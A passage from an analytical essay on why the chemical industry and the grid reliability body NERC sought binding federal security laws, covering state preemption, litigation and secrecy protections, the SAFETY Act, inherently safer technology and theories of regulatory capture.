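SecurityInfoWatch's *U.S. Chem Industry Fights State Regulation of Haz-Mat, Security* (2006) compared the ACC's request with the two main bills. The House bill, from Dan Lungren of California, would have overridden only state laws that would "frustrate" the federal rules. Its supporters disagreed about what this meant for states with stricter rules. Loretta Sanchez, who had helped negotiate the bill, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that states could still exceed the federal standard. Frank Pallone of New Jersey wrote to the committee that "frustrate" was unclear and that companies might use the word to delay or block state efforts. Susan Collins's Senate bill would have left state laws alone unless they conflicted with federal law.

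Neither bill passed, and Section 550, the short law that Congress passed in October 2006, didn't mention state law. State laws could still be challenged. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), courts can also strike down a state law that gets in the way of what Congress was trying to do, for instance if Congress wanted a uniform national system. The Department of Homeland Security used similar reasoning in its April 2007 rules, which declared that a state measure would have no effect if it conflicted with the federal program, hindered it or frustrated its purposes. Many agencies were making broad claims like this one, which Buzbee (2012) described as a major change in federal policy.

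The ACC had asked for federal security rules that states could not exceed. In December 2007, Congress instead amended Section 550 to let states and cities adopt stricter rules than the federal ones unless there was an "actual conflict" between the two. The 2014 act that replaced Section 550 had the same clause.

| Proposal or law | State rules that would survive |
|---|---|
| ACC's request, June 2006 | Only those "substantively the same as" the federal rules |
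| Lungren's House bill, June 2006 | Those that do not "frustrate" the federal rules |
| Collins's Senate bill | Those that do not conflict with federal law |
| Section 550, October 2006 | Not specified |
| DHS rules, April 2007 | Those that do not conflict with, hinder or frustrate the federal program |
| Amended Section 550, December 2007 | Stricter rules too, unless there is an "actual conflict" |

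The ACC still supported the program six months after the amendment, when Durbin (2008), in *Legislative Hearing on H.R. 5533, the Chemical Facilities Act of 2008*, asked Congress to make it permanent. Durbin still wanted more preemption, praising the department's position as a "necessary and reasonable balance" in line with federal laws on aviation, rail and port security, and objecting to how a new bill dealt with state law. But if a ceiling on state rules had been the ACC's main reason for wanting a federal law, its enthusiasm should have faded once Congress refused to provide one. Its support in 2008 is better evidence on this point than its support in 2006, when it could still hope that the department or the courts would override the states. The 2008 evidence isn't conclusive, because companies were already spending money to comply by then and may have wanted the rules to stay the same.

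CFATS only partly fits the pattern that critics of preemption often suspect, in which an industry asks for a weak federal program to get rid of strong state ones. The American Prospect (2017) uses the chemical industry as its example of this pattern. Durbin called CFATS "by far, more comprehensive and demanding" than the state programs, and said the department expected it to cost more than $8 billion over its first eight years. It provided for fines and shutdowns, which New York's law lacked. But it was weaker than New Jersey's order on chemical processes, because the department could not require any particular security measure. The ACC was willing to accept a costly federal rule, as the theory predicts, but it wanted one that left decisions about chemical processes to the companies.

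### Why the theory fits the grid poorly

NERC did not ask Congress to free utilities from state regulation. Cook told senators in 2001 that its bill would leave the states' powers over the safety, adequacy and reliability of electric service in place, unless a state did something inconsistent with NERC's rules. NERC had worked out these provisions with representatives of the states. The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners, which represents state regulators, joined the coalition behind the bill. It would have had little reason to join if the bill had been meant to take away its members' powers.

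State regulators and NERC mostly dealt with different equipment. About 80% of power outages happen on the local wires that deliver electricity to customers, according to Cook, and the bill left those wires entirely to the states. Utilities were also used to state regulators, who had set their retail prices for decades and decided which costs they could pass on to customers. If a state imposed a new reliability rule, its regulators might well let utilities charge customers for the cost of complying. Chemical companies had no such arrangement for security costs such as a new fence.

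The states could not have written a full set of rules for the high-voltage grid. The western grid alone runs from the Rocky Mountains to the Pacific and includes British Columbia, Alberta and part of Mexico's Baja California, so one state's rules would cover only a fraction of it. NERC complained that nobody had the authority to enforce rules across the whole system, whereas the ACC worried that too many governments would regulate the same industry.

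Overriding state law would not have closed the gap in FERC's jurisdiction either. FERC could not regulate a third of the transmission system, including lines owned by cities, rural cooperatives, most of Texas's utilities, and federal power agencies such as the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress had to extend federal authority to these owners to bring them under a common rule.

Canadian provinces share both the eastern and western grids with the United States, so the two countries need compatible rules. If FERC wrote the rules itself, an American agency would in effect be dictating to Canadian companies, which Cook said they would find unacceptable. NERC already had Canadian members, so it could write one set of rules for both countries, supervised by FERC in the United States and by Canadian regulators in Canada.

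When Congress passed Section 215 in 2005, it kept the bargain with the states. A state can act to protect the safety, adequacy and reliability of its electric service as long as it does nothing inconsistent with a federal reliability standard. If NERC or an affected company thinks a state's action is inconsistent with a standard, it can ask FERC to decide, and FERC has 90 days to do so. After consulting the state and NERC, FERC can suspend the action until it decides. NERC can't set standards for whether a state has enough power plants, which is still up to the state.

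Congress also made an exception for New York, which already had its own reliability council and stricter rules. New York may require greater reliability within the state if this doesn't make the grid less reliable elsewhere. No other state has this explicit permission, so a stricter rule in another state might count as inconsistent with the federal standard. Section 215 could therefore limit how strict state rules can be in some cases. But the utilities had not faced a wave of strict state reliability laws before they asked for the federal law, and the states had agreed to its general approach.

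### The public's interest in a single rule

A federal rule can also benefit the public, whatever a company's reasons for wanting it. Balboni told the House Committee on Homeland Security that chemical plant security was "only as strong as its weakest link". New York could do everything right and still be in danger from plants across the river in New Jersey. Balboni was willing to let federal law take precedence over New York's for this reason and because the federal bill had penalties that the state's law lacked.

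But the weakest-link argument supports only a federal minimum. New York would be safer if Congress made careless states do more, but not if it stopped New Jersey from exceeding the minimum. P. J. Crowley of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, made this point to the committee by noting that the No Child Left Behind Act set minimum standards for schools but still let states offer advanced courses.

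Pallone argued that New Jersey had good reason to go further because it was the most densely populated state and had many chemical plants and refineries. Johnston illustrates the general point with three states that each have a polluted lake. Cleaning a lake costs $100, and the benefit is $20 in the first state, $110 in the second and $150 in the third. If each state decides for itself, the second and third clean their lakes and gain $60 between them. If a federal law makes all three clean their lakes, they spend $300 for a benefit of $280 and lose $20 overall. Johnston uses the example to show the cost of forcing every state to act. A ceiling that kept the lakes dirty would also be a mistake, because the second and third states would lose their $60 gain.

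The risk tiers in CFATS avoided some of this problem, because a plant in a crowded part of New Jersey did not have to meet the same standard as one in the desert. The federal government could still set the standard too low or leave out something a state considered important. *The Law of Preemption* (National Association of Attorneys General, 2020) reports commentators' broader concern that the spread of preemptive federal laws has made it harder for states to govern effectively and answer to their voters. New York and New Jersey had both acted on chemical security before Congress did.

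The best public-interest argument for a ceiling is that one state's strict rule can harm its neighbors. Johnston's example assumes that all the costs and benefits of cleaning a lake stay in one state, but chemicals are shipped across state lines. The refiners' association warned the House Committee on Homeland Security that a plant that stored less of a hazardous chemical would need more deliveries by truck, train or barge. Some of the danger would then move to towns along the route, perhaps in another state. Crowley replied that shipments were a reason to look for safer chemicals, since a city that had stopped using chlorine gas could still have tank cars of it passing through. New Jersey's order required a study, and the plant's owner could reject any change that would only put more trucks on the road, so the order did not force anyone to move the danger elsewhere.

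## The case that industry wanted protection from lawsuits and disclosure

A long blackout or a successful attack on a chemical plant would bring lawsuits, and a federal security law can affect who wins them. Companies may therefore want such a law to help them in court.

Liability cover comes in four forms. A compliance defense defeats a claim if the company can show that it obeyed the rule. A bar on private enforcement lets only the government take a company to court for breaking the rule, although injured people may still sue over their injuries. Secrecy keeps security records from the public and sometimes from the other side's lawyers. A cap limits what a company must pay after a terrorist attack, usually to the amount of its insurance. In July 2005, Durbin told the Senate what the ACC wanted in a chemical security law, and his list included only secrecy among these four.

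### Secrecy for security records

Durbin called information about a plant's weak points and defenses "literally a roadmap for terrorists". He said a law that made companies create such records and then allowed their release would be "worse than the status quo".

Under the voluntary code, a company kept its vulnerability assessment in its own files. Under a binding rule, DHS would hold a copy that anyone could request under the Freedom of Information Act. The ACC needed secrecy mainly because of the law it was asking for, so secrecy was a condition of its support and doesn't explain why it wanted a law. A DHS program already protected records that companies shared voluntarily from disclosure, though Durbin complained that DHS had been slow to set it up.

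Congress gave the ACC what it asked for. Section 550 gave records produced under it the same protection from disclosure as the records of chemical plants regulated by the Coast Guard. In enforcement proceedings, everyone had to treat them as if they were classified. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created a new category for these records, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI). In its 2007 rules, DHS took the view that CVI was exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and that state public-records laws could not force anyone to release it. State and local officials could see CVI if they needed it for work on plant security.

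DHS kept more information secret than Durbin's argument required. One commenter on the draft rules suggested publishing DHS's approval letters, without the sensitive details, so that a plant's neighbors would know whether it was complying. DHS answered that it had no plans to notify the public about local plants. A list of approved plants would hardly be a roadmap for terrorists, although they could use it to work out which plants DHS had not yet approved.

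At the hearing where Durbin testified, Senator Joseph Lieberman worried that many people living near chemical plants had not been told what to do in an accident or attack. Senator George Voinovich pointed out that "right-to-know" laws already made companies disclose what was inside their plants and plan for emergencies. CFATS did not restrict those disclosures, because DHS limited CVI to information that companies developed under Section 550.

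The Congressional Research Service noted that keeping information from terrorists might be the cheapest way to reduce the risk, but that it would also leave the public less informed and plant owners less accountable. A company could believe that secrecy made its plant safer and also welcome the reduced scrutiny. DHS's own practice supports the security argument. It had no plants to shield from criticism under the program, but it still designated its guidance for companies as CVI because the guidance described specific defenses against attack.

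### Private suits to enforce the rules

Some federal laws let private citizens sue companies that break them, but Section 550 gave only the Secretary of Homeland Security a right to sue a plant's owner or operator to enforce it. The CFATS rules, in FindLaw's *Third party actions*, apply the same limit to claims for damages and to injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. A neighbor who discovered that a plant had stopped guarding its gate could report it to DHS but could not use CFATS to sue the plant.

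DHS also concluded that nobody could sue the department to make it enforce the section. Several members of Congress objected that this went too far. One said Congress had meant to rule out only citizen suits against the plants.

There is much less evidence that the industry asked for this protection. Susan Collins's Senate bill already contained a similar bar, according to the Congressional Research Service. Several people who commented on the draft CFATS rules supported the bar, and one did not want plants distracted by worries about how their security work "might be used in private tort litigation". But DHS did not name them, so they may or may not have included the ACC. Cooper (2007) submitted *Comments on Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* to DHS on behalf of about 300 makers and importers of specialty chemicals, most of them small businesses. None of Cooper's six main points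 concerned lawsuits, though the comments had a section on CVI. All these comments came after Congress passed Section 550, so they can show that some companies liked the bar but not that it was a reason for lobbying.

DHS's position was that the rules created no new right to sue. They did not take away existing rights, so people injured in an attack could still bring an ordinary negligence claim under state law. A labor union therefore overstated the clause's effect when it told DHS that the clause gave chemical plants immunity and might encourage them to ignore parts of the rules.

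### How a binding rule changes a negligence case

To win a negligence case, an injured person has to show that the company did not take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Following a binding rule is evidence of reasonable care, but it is rarely a complete defense because courts usually treat such rules as a minimum. Breaking the rule can hurt the company more than following it helps, because in many states violating a safety law meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred is negligence in itself. In other states, it is evidence of negligence. A binding rule can therefore increase a company's exposure to lawsuits as well as reduce it.

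Congress can make compliance a complete defense, but Section 550 contains no such clause. Durbin asked for "credit" for what ACC members had done under their code, but this meant credit toward DHS's requirements, not a defense in court.

Suppose attackers drive a truck through the gate of a chemical plant and release a toxic gas, causing $60 million of injuries to neighbors. If the only security standard is the ACC's voluntary code, the neighbors' lawyers will argue that a reasonable company would have blocked the gate, and will point to the code and to the crash gates at DuPont's sites. The company will reply that no law required a barrier and that the attackers caused the harm. Say the neighbors have a 40% chance of winning.

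Under CFATS, the neighbors' chance of winning depends largely on the plant's security plan. If DHS had approved a plan without a barrier and the company had followed it, a jury might hesitate to demand more than the government had, and that chance might fall to 20%. If the plan called for a guard at the gate and the company had cut the weekend shift to save money, it might rise to 80%. The company would also find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack, since DHS had told it that the plant was high-risk.

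| Situation | Neighbors' chance of winning | Company's expected damages |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code only | 40% | $24 million |
| CFATS, company followed its plan | 20% | $12 million |
| CFATS, company broke its plan | 80% | $48 million |
| CFATS, company broke its plan and the court never sees it | 50% | $30 million |

The probabilities are invented, but they show which companies might gain. When the court can see the plan, CFATS lowers a company's expected damages only if the company is more than two-thirds likely to be following its plan on the day of the attack. The law could therefore benefit a well-run company but would hurt a careless one. Many ACC members had already done most of their security work, so they might have expected to gain. But Durbin did not make this argument to the Senate, and attributing it to the ACC would be a guess.

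The table's last row shows how secrecy can also protect a company in court. The neighbors need the security plan to prove that the company broke it, but the plan is CVI, and they may be unable to use it unless DHS agrees. If that cuts their chance of winning from 80% to 50%, the company gains from CFATS as long as it is more than one-third likely to be following its plan. The ACC asked for secrecy on security grounds, and Durbin's testimony does not connect secrecy with lawsuits, but it could still have helped companies defend against them.

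One commenter warned DHS that the secrecy rules could stop injury and workers' compensation claims altogether, because workers exposed to a chemical would be unable to find out what it was. DHS replied that the mere mention of a chemical might not count as CVI, and that if it did, the Secretary could release CVI for such cases. The rules also let a plant's owner or operator ask DHS to give its view in any lawsuit involving the rules. An industry group welcomed this option, which could help a company whose best evidence was secret, but the clause did not extend it to injured neighbors.

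### The SAFETY Act

Companies that wanted a cap on terrorism damages could already apply for one under the Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act (SAFETY Act), which Congress passed in 2002, four years before Section 550. According to *The SAFETY Act* (Jones and Tiao, 2019), a company asks DHS to approve an anti-terrorism "technology", which can be a product, a service or even the company's own security program. The approval lasts five years, and its legal protections apply only if DHS declares that an attack was an act of terrorism.

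DHS grants two levels of approval. "Designation" caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance DHS requires it to carry, rules out punitive damages and sends all lawsuits to federal court. "Certification" adds the government contractor defense, which defeats most claims. An injured person can overcome that defense only with clear and convincing evidence that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct in giving information to DHS. At either level, only the seller can be sued, so customers that use the technology are immune.

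If DHS had designated the security program at the plant in the truck example and required $10 million of insurance, the neighbors could have recovered no more than $10 million on covered claims. This cap would have applied with or without CFATS. Companies could get the same protection for voluntary security work, so wanting it gave them no reason to ask Congress for a binding rule.

The chemical industry made some use of the act, though few large companies seem to have gone as far as Dow by 2014. Dow's chief security officer, Scott (2014), told senators in *Charting a Path Forward for the Chemical Facilities Anti-Terrorism Standards Program* that Dow was believed to be the only chemical company with designation for both its site security and its distribution security. Others may have had only one of the two.

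The ACC also obtained approval for its code, which it describes as a Qualified Anti-Terrorism Technology, the act's term for something DHS has designated. After updating the code in 2021, the ACC told members that their deadline for adopting the new version might change "pending SAFETY Act approval". The ACC must value this protection if it is willing to adjust its timetable for it. But the notice came some fifteen years after the ACC lobbied for a federal law, and it concerned the voluntary code.

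Von Knebel's case study *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, which is meant to draw lessons for AI standards, infers that reducing legal risk was one motive for the code. It claims that companies following the code "can not be held liable" for losses in an attack. This exaggerates the protection, because designation caps damages but does not abolish them. The case study also quotes a report that some insurers cut premiums for environmental liability by up to 30% for companies that implemented Responsible Care.

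The American Chemistry Council (ACC) was thinking about lawsuits when it wrote the code. Its *Implementation Guide for Responsible Care® Security Code of Management Practices* (2002) carries a disclaimer that the association was not taking on companies' legal duties to warn and train their workers. But the insurance discounts, like approval under the SAFETY Act, came with a voluntary code, so they might explain why companies joined Responsible Care but not why those companies asked for binding rules under CFATS.

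The evidence about power companies is thinner. Jones and Tiao report that some utilities had taken steps to get their security programs approved, but name none. *Beyond CIP Compliance*, an article in the trade magazine T&D World, also sets out the act's protections. The Department of Homeland Security's *Certifications* lists ten approvals from February to June 2023, including a cybersecurity standard for oil and gas pipelines, a control system for power plants and the security program at the St. Louis Cardinals' baseball stadium. None of the ten belongs to an electric utility or a chemical maker. Such companies may still have sought approval, since the list covers only a few months and companies can ask the department to keep their approval confidential.

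### Blackout lawsuits and utility rates

Utilities had some protection from lawsuits long before Section 215. A utility's tariff, the schedule of prices and terms it files with its regulator, often limits what customers can claim for an outage. A typical clause excludes claims for ordinary negligence but not for gross negligence, or extreme carelessness. According to Jones and Tiao, these limits predate concern about terrorists causing widespread blackouts. Utilities have often had to pay something after major outages despite the limits, and deregulation has weakened the limits further.

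The utilities could therefore have used some new protection, but Section 215 has no compliance defense and no cap on damages. The law may even have weakened their position in court. Jones and Tiao note that regulators tend to investigate after a widespread outage, and that many of these investigations end in settlements with a finding that the utility violated reliability standards. A customer can use this finding as evidence of negligence or even gross negligence, and if a court finds gross negligence, the claim could fall outside the tariff's limits. Jones and Tiao's firm advises companies on such risks, so it has a reason to emphasize them, but the legal reasoning is sound. If utilities had mainly wanted fewer lawsuits, it would have been odd for them to support enforceable standards without a compliance defense.

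The utilities had a better financial reason to want binding rules, because their customers might pay for compliance. The 2005 act that created Section 215 also required FERC to let utilities recover the prudent costs of complying with the mandatory standards. Under a later law, FERC (2023) adopted a rule to encourage utilities to invest in advanced cybersecurity and share information about threats. Cook had complained in 2001 that rates no longer covered the cost of reliability, so a company already paying to follow NERC's rules could gain from a law that made the expense easier to pass on to customers. Independent generators that sold power at market prices had no assurance of recovering these costs.

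## The case that industry wanted to write the rules

The ACC and NERC told Congress in detail what binding rules should require and who should write them. Critics of both industries suspect regulatory capture. Economists have several theories of how a company can profit from regulation, and each makes a different prediction about the rules the company will ask for.

### How companies can profit from regulation

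George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Politicians supply it in return for votes and money. The customers who pay for it rarely fight back, because each loses only a little, while a few companies each gain a lot. Stigler expected an industry to seek subsidies, fixed prices, barriers to new competitors, or help against substitutes for its products. If this theory explains the two security laws, they should contain at least one of these favors.

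Steven Salop and David Scheffman, in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), showed that a company can gain even from a rule that costs it money. Suppose a rule makes every chemical plant spend $200,000 a year on guards. A plant that makes a million tons a year pays 20 cents a ton, and one that makes 50,000 tons pays $4 a ton. If the small plants set the market price and pass on the full cost, the price rises by $4 a ton and the large plant earns an extra $3.80 on each ton. If a company's sales hold steady, it gains whenever the rule raises the price by more than it raises the company's average cost. On this theory, large companies should ask for uniform, detailed requirements that they already meet, and small companies should object.

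In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explained how laws that enrich someone can still win public support. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass it. Yandle's theory predicts that moral advocates and people who stand to profit will support the same rule for different reasons.

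### Safer chemicals or stronger fences

The ACC's most disputed request concerned inherently safer technology, which reduces a hazard instead of guarding it. Andress (2005), who testified for the campaign group Environmental Defense at the same Senate hearing as Durbin, gave the example of Cleveland's drinking water. The city had disinfected it for 85 years with chlorine gas, delivered in rail cars that could have released a toxic cloud. In 1999 the water division began replacing the gas at three plants, and by early 2001 the rail cars were gone. The two Cleveland plants on Andress's list of conversions switched to hypochlorite, the active ingredient in household bleach. After the change, which cost about $700,000 at one plant, an attacker who got past the fence would have no chlorine gas to release.

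Andress argued that fences and guards would never be enough. A reporter had walked through an unguarded gate at a Baltimore plant, reached two full rail cars of chlorine and left without being stopped. The plant had already passed the outside verification that the ACC's code required, and it was also subject to the Coast Guard's rules and the city's ordinance. Companies estimated that about 110 US plants each had more than a million people living in the area that a worst-case release could affect. These figures count everyone in the area, though a real cloud would drift over only part of it.

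Andress wanted Congress to make plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals look for ways to replace them, use less of them or store less on site. Companies would have to make any practical changes. A company could refuse if no safer process was feasible, if every alternative cost far too much compared with the damage an accident could do, or if the change would create an equal or greater hazard. Its chief executive would then sign a public certificate, and DHS could intervene if the company had acted in bad faith.

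Labor organizations had also warned about the danger to workers and neighbors before the 2001 attacks, according to Andress. Gerald Poje, a toxicologist who had recently left the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, was a more independent witness. In *Improving the Management of Chemical Security*, Poje (2005) told the senators that the "ultimate solutions" lay in reducing the volume and toxicity of the chemicals, and that some processes were overdue for change. But he asked Congress for research and help in spreading safer technology, and did not ask it to let officials order changes.

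Durbin agreed that the idea was sound and claimed it as the industry's own. Nine experts, all working for ACC members at the time, had written the leading reference book on it. Seven of the ten ACC plants that GAO visited had changed their processes as part of their security work. But the ACC opposed letting the government approve or reject plants' decisions about their processes.

One of the ACC's reasons was that a change can move a risk instead of removing it. If a plant replaces a toxic chemical with a milder one that reacts only at higher temperature and pressure, the neighbors may be safer but the workers in more danger. Durbin also pointed out that engineers thought chlorofluorocarbons were inherently safer because they don't burn, before discovering that they might damage the ozone layer. The ACC's other main reason was that there was no agreed way to measure how inherently safe a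 plant was, so an official could not say whether a company had done enough. The Environmental Protection Agency had concluded in 1996 that making plants submit several process options for review would not lead to greater advances in safety.

The chlorofluorocarbon example is the weakest of these arguments. The companies that sold the chemicals didn't foresee the damage either, so the example gives no reason to trust a company's judgment over an official's. Andress's plan also already had an exemption for changes that would create an equal or greater hazard. The lack of a measure is a harder problem, because DHS would have had to decide plant by plant what was practical, and companies would have contested its decisions. But this objection is much weaker against a rule like New Jersey's, which only required companies to study their options.

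Durbin added that companies had their own reasons to choose safer processes, which typically reduced their long-term costs. Andress, who had researched hundreds of water and wastewater plants, doubted that this was enough. Plant managers dealt with questions about budgets and water quality every day, and had little interest in disasters that seemed remote. Many changed only when someone pressed them. After the 2001 attacks, Cincinnati's mayor set up a task force that found a wastewater plant was the greatest single danger to residents, and the city eliminated the danger within weeks.

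Water plants were also the easiest to convert. All 15 of the conversions that Andress listed were at water or wastewater plants, which can disinfect water in several ways. A company whose business is making chlorine can't eliminate it. Durbin cited a GAO official's view that plants that use or store such chemicals can generally switch more easily than plants that manufacture them. Congress then exempted public water systems and wastewater works from Section 550, so the law left out the plants with the strongest case for safer technology. Durbin's testimony contains no request for this exemption.

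### Performance standards and credit for the code

The ACC also wanted performance standards, which would let each plant choose its own security measures. Durbin argued that plants differ too much for a single list of measures, and repeated a DHS official's warning that terrorists could plan around predictable defenses. Performance standards do give companies a lot of discretion, and compliance is harder to check because an inspector can measure a fence more easily than judge whether a perimeter is secure. But they are a poor way to burden smaller rivals, because a small plant can pick the cheapest measure that works. A company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would have done better to lobby for a rule requiring equipment it had already installed, such as crash gates.

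Andress suspected the ACC of wanting federal standards only if its own members got "special exemptions", which Durbin denied. Both accepted that DHS should give companies credit for earlier work, but they disagreed about how closely it should check that work first. Andress wanted DHS to examine each plant against every part of the law, because the ACC's guidelines were vague, it had not set suitable qualifications for its outside verifiers, and nobody collected enough information to tell whether members were complying.

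Andress also quoted Sal DePasquale, a former Georgia Pacific employee who had helped develop the code and now called it "smoke and mirrors". DePasquale overstated the problem in saying that the code did not make companies do anything about the weaknesses they found, since it required improvements in proportion to the risk. The criticism that it set no minimum standard of defense was better founded. Without a minimum, a company could follow the code and still have weak security, so automatic credit would have substantially benefited the ACC's members.

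Section 550 let DHS accept a private program only if it met the department's own standards, so it did not give them automatic credit. This was close to what Andress wanted. The ACC did better on performance standards, which the section required, and on chemical processes, because DHS could not demand any particular measure. If a plant proposed to protect ten rail cars of chlorine with a fence and two guards, DHS could reject the plan because it would not stop a truck. The owner could then choose whether to install a stronger gate or keep less chlorine, and DHS could not insist that the plant switch to bleach.

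CFATS did give companies some reason to keep less chlorine on site, because a plant holding less than the set quantity of each listed chemical did not have to fill in the screening questionnaire. In 2007, Congress also let states keep stricter rules, so New Jersey could continue requiring its studies.

Stigler's theory fits this result only loosely. Section 550 contained no subsidy, fixed price or barrier to new competitors. A duty to replace dangerous chemicals could have reduced sales for the companies that made them, so blocking it arguably protected them from substitutes. The sales at stake may have been modest, though, because 11 of the 15 plants on Andress's list switched to hypochlorite, which manufacturers make from chlorine, and only four switched to ultraviolet light.

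Raising rivals' costs is no more convincing as a motive. Durbin described the chemical industry as the country's largest exporter, with $91 billion in foreign sales. Foreign competitors would not have to follow an American security law, so in many markets the ACC's members could not expect higher prices to cover the cost of complying.

Yandle's theory fits better. Environmental groups and the ACC both asked for a binding federal law, and Congress kept the part both wanted and dropped the duty that only the environmental groups wanted. But Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers wanted the same ban, whereas Andress and Durbin argued in the same hearing about what the law should say.

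### How NERC makes a standard

NERC asked for a much larger role than the ACC did. Cook told senators in 2001 that an independent industry body should write and enforce the grid's rules, as one does in the securities industry. Two panels, one convened by NERC and the other by the Secretary of Energy, had recommended this arrangement. Congress adopted it in Section 215.

Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024), in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, describe how NERC makes a standard. Any member can propose one. A standards committee decides whether to pursue it and, if so, drafts the text. The committee has two elected representatives from each of ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators and large customers. In 2023 most of its members came from large utilities.

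The draft then goes to a ballot of more than 400 registered voters in the same ten segments and needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass. If it passes, NERC's board can adopt or reject it but can't change the wording. NERC files an adopted standard with FERC, which can approve it or send it back. Section 215 (U.S. Code, 2014) applies the same procedure to every change to an existing standard. In 2010, NERC's part of the process took an average of 21.7 months.

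FERC can't write or amend a standard, but it can order NERC to produce one on a specific matter. Moot asks in *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC?* how specific such an order can be. Suppose a standard tells utilities to relieve an overloaded line within a "reasonable" time and FERC would prefer 30 minutes. FERC can tell NERC to set a time limit, but if it also says the limit must be 30 minutes, it has in effect written the standard. Congress let FERC demand changes but also required it to give weight to NERC's technical expertise, and left the boundary between the two unclear.

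FERC tested that boundary on one day in March 2010, when it issued several orders that criticized NERC's work or demanded changes. One gave NERC six months to produce a standard on swings in the grid's frequency. People in the industry called the orders the "March Massacre", and an industry representative argued that FERC would never match the industry's expertise and should not try.

### Whether the process favors established utilities

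The practical case for this system is strong. Cook said that hundreds of industry volunteers helped write NERC's standards, and that FERC had neither the expertise nor the staff to replace them. Canadian companies would also have refused to take orders from an American agency. Macey and colleagues, who want to give FERC much more control, agree that expertise is still the best argument for NERC, and note that FERC has trouble paying engineers enough to hire them away from industry. First and Faugust describe a novel arrangement that combined the industry's technical knowledge with "significant federal oversight".

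Macey and colleagues object that established utilities have too much influence over the resulting standards. A traditional utility that owns power plants and transmission lines and serves customers can vote in all three segments, while a company that owns only wind farms usually votes in one. Utilities also have a lot of influence in the regional bodies and grid operators that vote in two more segments. Macey and colleagues conclude that the major utilities can in practice veto a standard.

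Companies in three of the ten voting segments could have blocked a standard in 2023. Each segment has equal weight, except that a segment with fewer than ten voters counts for less. Five segments were that small, with 26 voters between them. If each of these voters counts as a tenth of a segment and everyone votes, the ten segments are worth 7.6 votes in total, and opponents need just over 2.5 to block a standard. Companies that controlled the segments for transmission owners and for utilities that serve customers would have 2 votes, and would need the support of only a little over half of the generators.

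But the weighting also helps customers. The two customer segments had eight of the 473 registered voters, or 1.7%, while under the same assumption they would have about 10.5% of the weighted vote. The utilities' advantage comes mostly from being able to vote in several segments, and NERC could end it by limiting each company to one segment.

Utilities' influence over the ballot matters only if they use it against the public. Macey and colleagues argue that NERC's standards and reports favor large coal, gas and nuclear plants, many of which utilities own, and have been slow to adapt to solar and wind power. In November 2022 FERC found that NERC had not dealt with the most common reliability problems of solar farms, wind farms and batteries, and proposed to give it 90 days to plan new standards. NERC had already studied and reported on these problems.

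NERC's slowness over cold weather is more troubling, because the public's interest was clearer. After several cold spells in the South, FERC repeatedly recommended mandatory standards for protecting power plants against the cold, but NERC and its regional bodies held back. A winter storm in February 2021 killed at least 246 people in Texas, most of them because they lost power. Cold damage to the power plants' own equipment was the main cause of the lost generation. NERC finally began work on a mandatory standard after this storm. Its delay had saved plant owners money and harmed the public, as we would expect if the industry had captured NERC. But a slow committee with no bad motives might have delayed just as long.

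Macey and colleagues say they can't prove that utilities manipulate their planning rules to keep out competing transmission lines, and they call the evidence circumstantial. Most of their examples also date from long after 2005. These examples show how utilities could use the system once they had it, but solar and wind companies were a minor threat when NERC was lobbying for the law.

Older evidence bears more directly on NERC's motives. In 1991 its president wrote to members of Congress and their staff, expressed concern about proposals to make FERC responsible for reliability, and suggested an amendment that would keep the job with NERC and its regional councils. This was nine years before the summer of violations that Cook described to the Senate, so NERC was trying to keep control of the rules well before it made that case against free riders. In 1997 power marketers, which buy and resell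 electricity, filed a complaint that NERC's requirements for labeling transactions let utilities discriminate against them. The Energy Secretary's panel was worried enough about bias to say that reliability bodies should become "truly independent of commercial interests".

NERC responded by replacing the industry representatives on its board with independent trustees, and Congress later required board independence in Section 215. These changes made capture harder, but NERC's members still elect the committee that chooses the trustees, and the industry still drafts and votes on every standard.

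### What the industries asked for and what they got

| Industry | Request | What Congress enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Performance standards | Granted |
| Chemicals | Credit for work under the ACC's code | DHS may accept a private program, but only if it meets DHS's standards |
| Chemicals | No official review of safer-technology decisions | DHS can't reject a plan for lacking a particular measure, but can reject one that falls short of the standards |
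| Chemicals | Inspection and enforcement by DHS | Granted, with fines and shutdowns |
| Electricity | An industry body writes and enforces the rules | Granted; FERC must approve each standard |
| Electricity | Oversight by FERC within the United States | Granted; FERC can also order new standards and bring its own cases |
| Electricity | Rules for every operator and user of the high-voltage grid | Granted, including city-owned and cooperative utilities |
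| Electricity | Respect for the industry's technical expertise | FERC must give it due weight, except on competition |

Both industries got most of what they wanted, but the two laws gave them different kinds of influence. The ACC persuaded Congress to limit what DHS could demand, but DHS wrote the standards. NERC won the right to write the standards itself, though FERC kept the final decision on each one.

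### What would prove capture

Companies can influence a law without capturing it. They know more about their equipment than legislators do, and an expert with nothing to gain might have recommended the same rules. Richard Falkenrath, a former White House homeland security adviser, had complained that the government had done essentially nothing since 2001 to make chemical plants less vulnerable. Yet by Durbin's account, he agreed with the ACC that the government should not be able to order companies to reduce their hazards. FERC also challenged the industry by ordering changes to most of the first grid standards it approved.

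To prove capture, a critic would have to show that a different rule would have served the public better and that the industry's influence prevented it. For chemical plants, the best evidence would be cases in which the owner refused a safer process that was cheap and practical, and that DHS would have required if Section 550 had allowed it. A few such cases would be more persuasive than many examples like Cleveland's water plants, because the law exempted water plants.

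For the grid, researchers could examine NERC's ballots and ask independent engineers to judge the standards that failed. If utilities mostly voted down sound standards that would have helped new competitors, that would suggest they wanted to keep rivals out. If they opposed expensive standards of every kind, they were probably just trying to save money. Neither result would settle why NERC asked for the law. The most useful evidence on that question would be letters and minutes from the years when it was lobbying.

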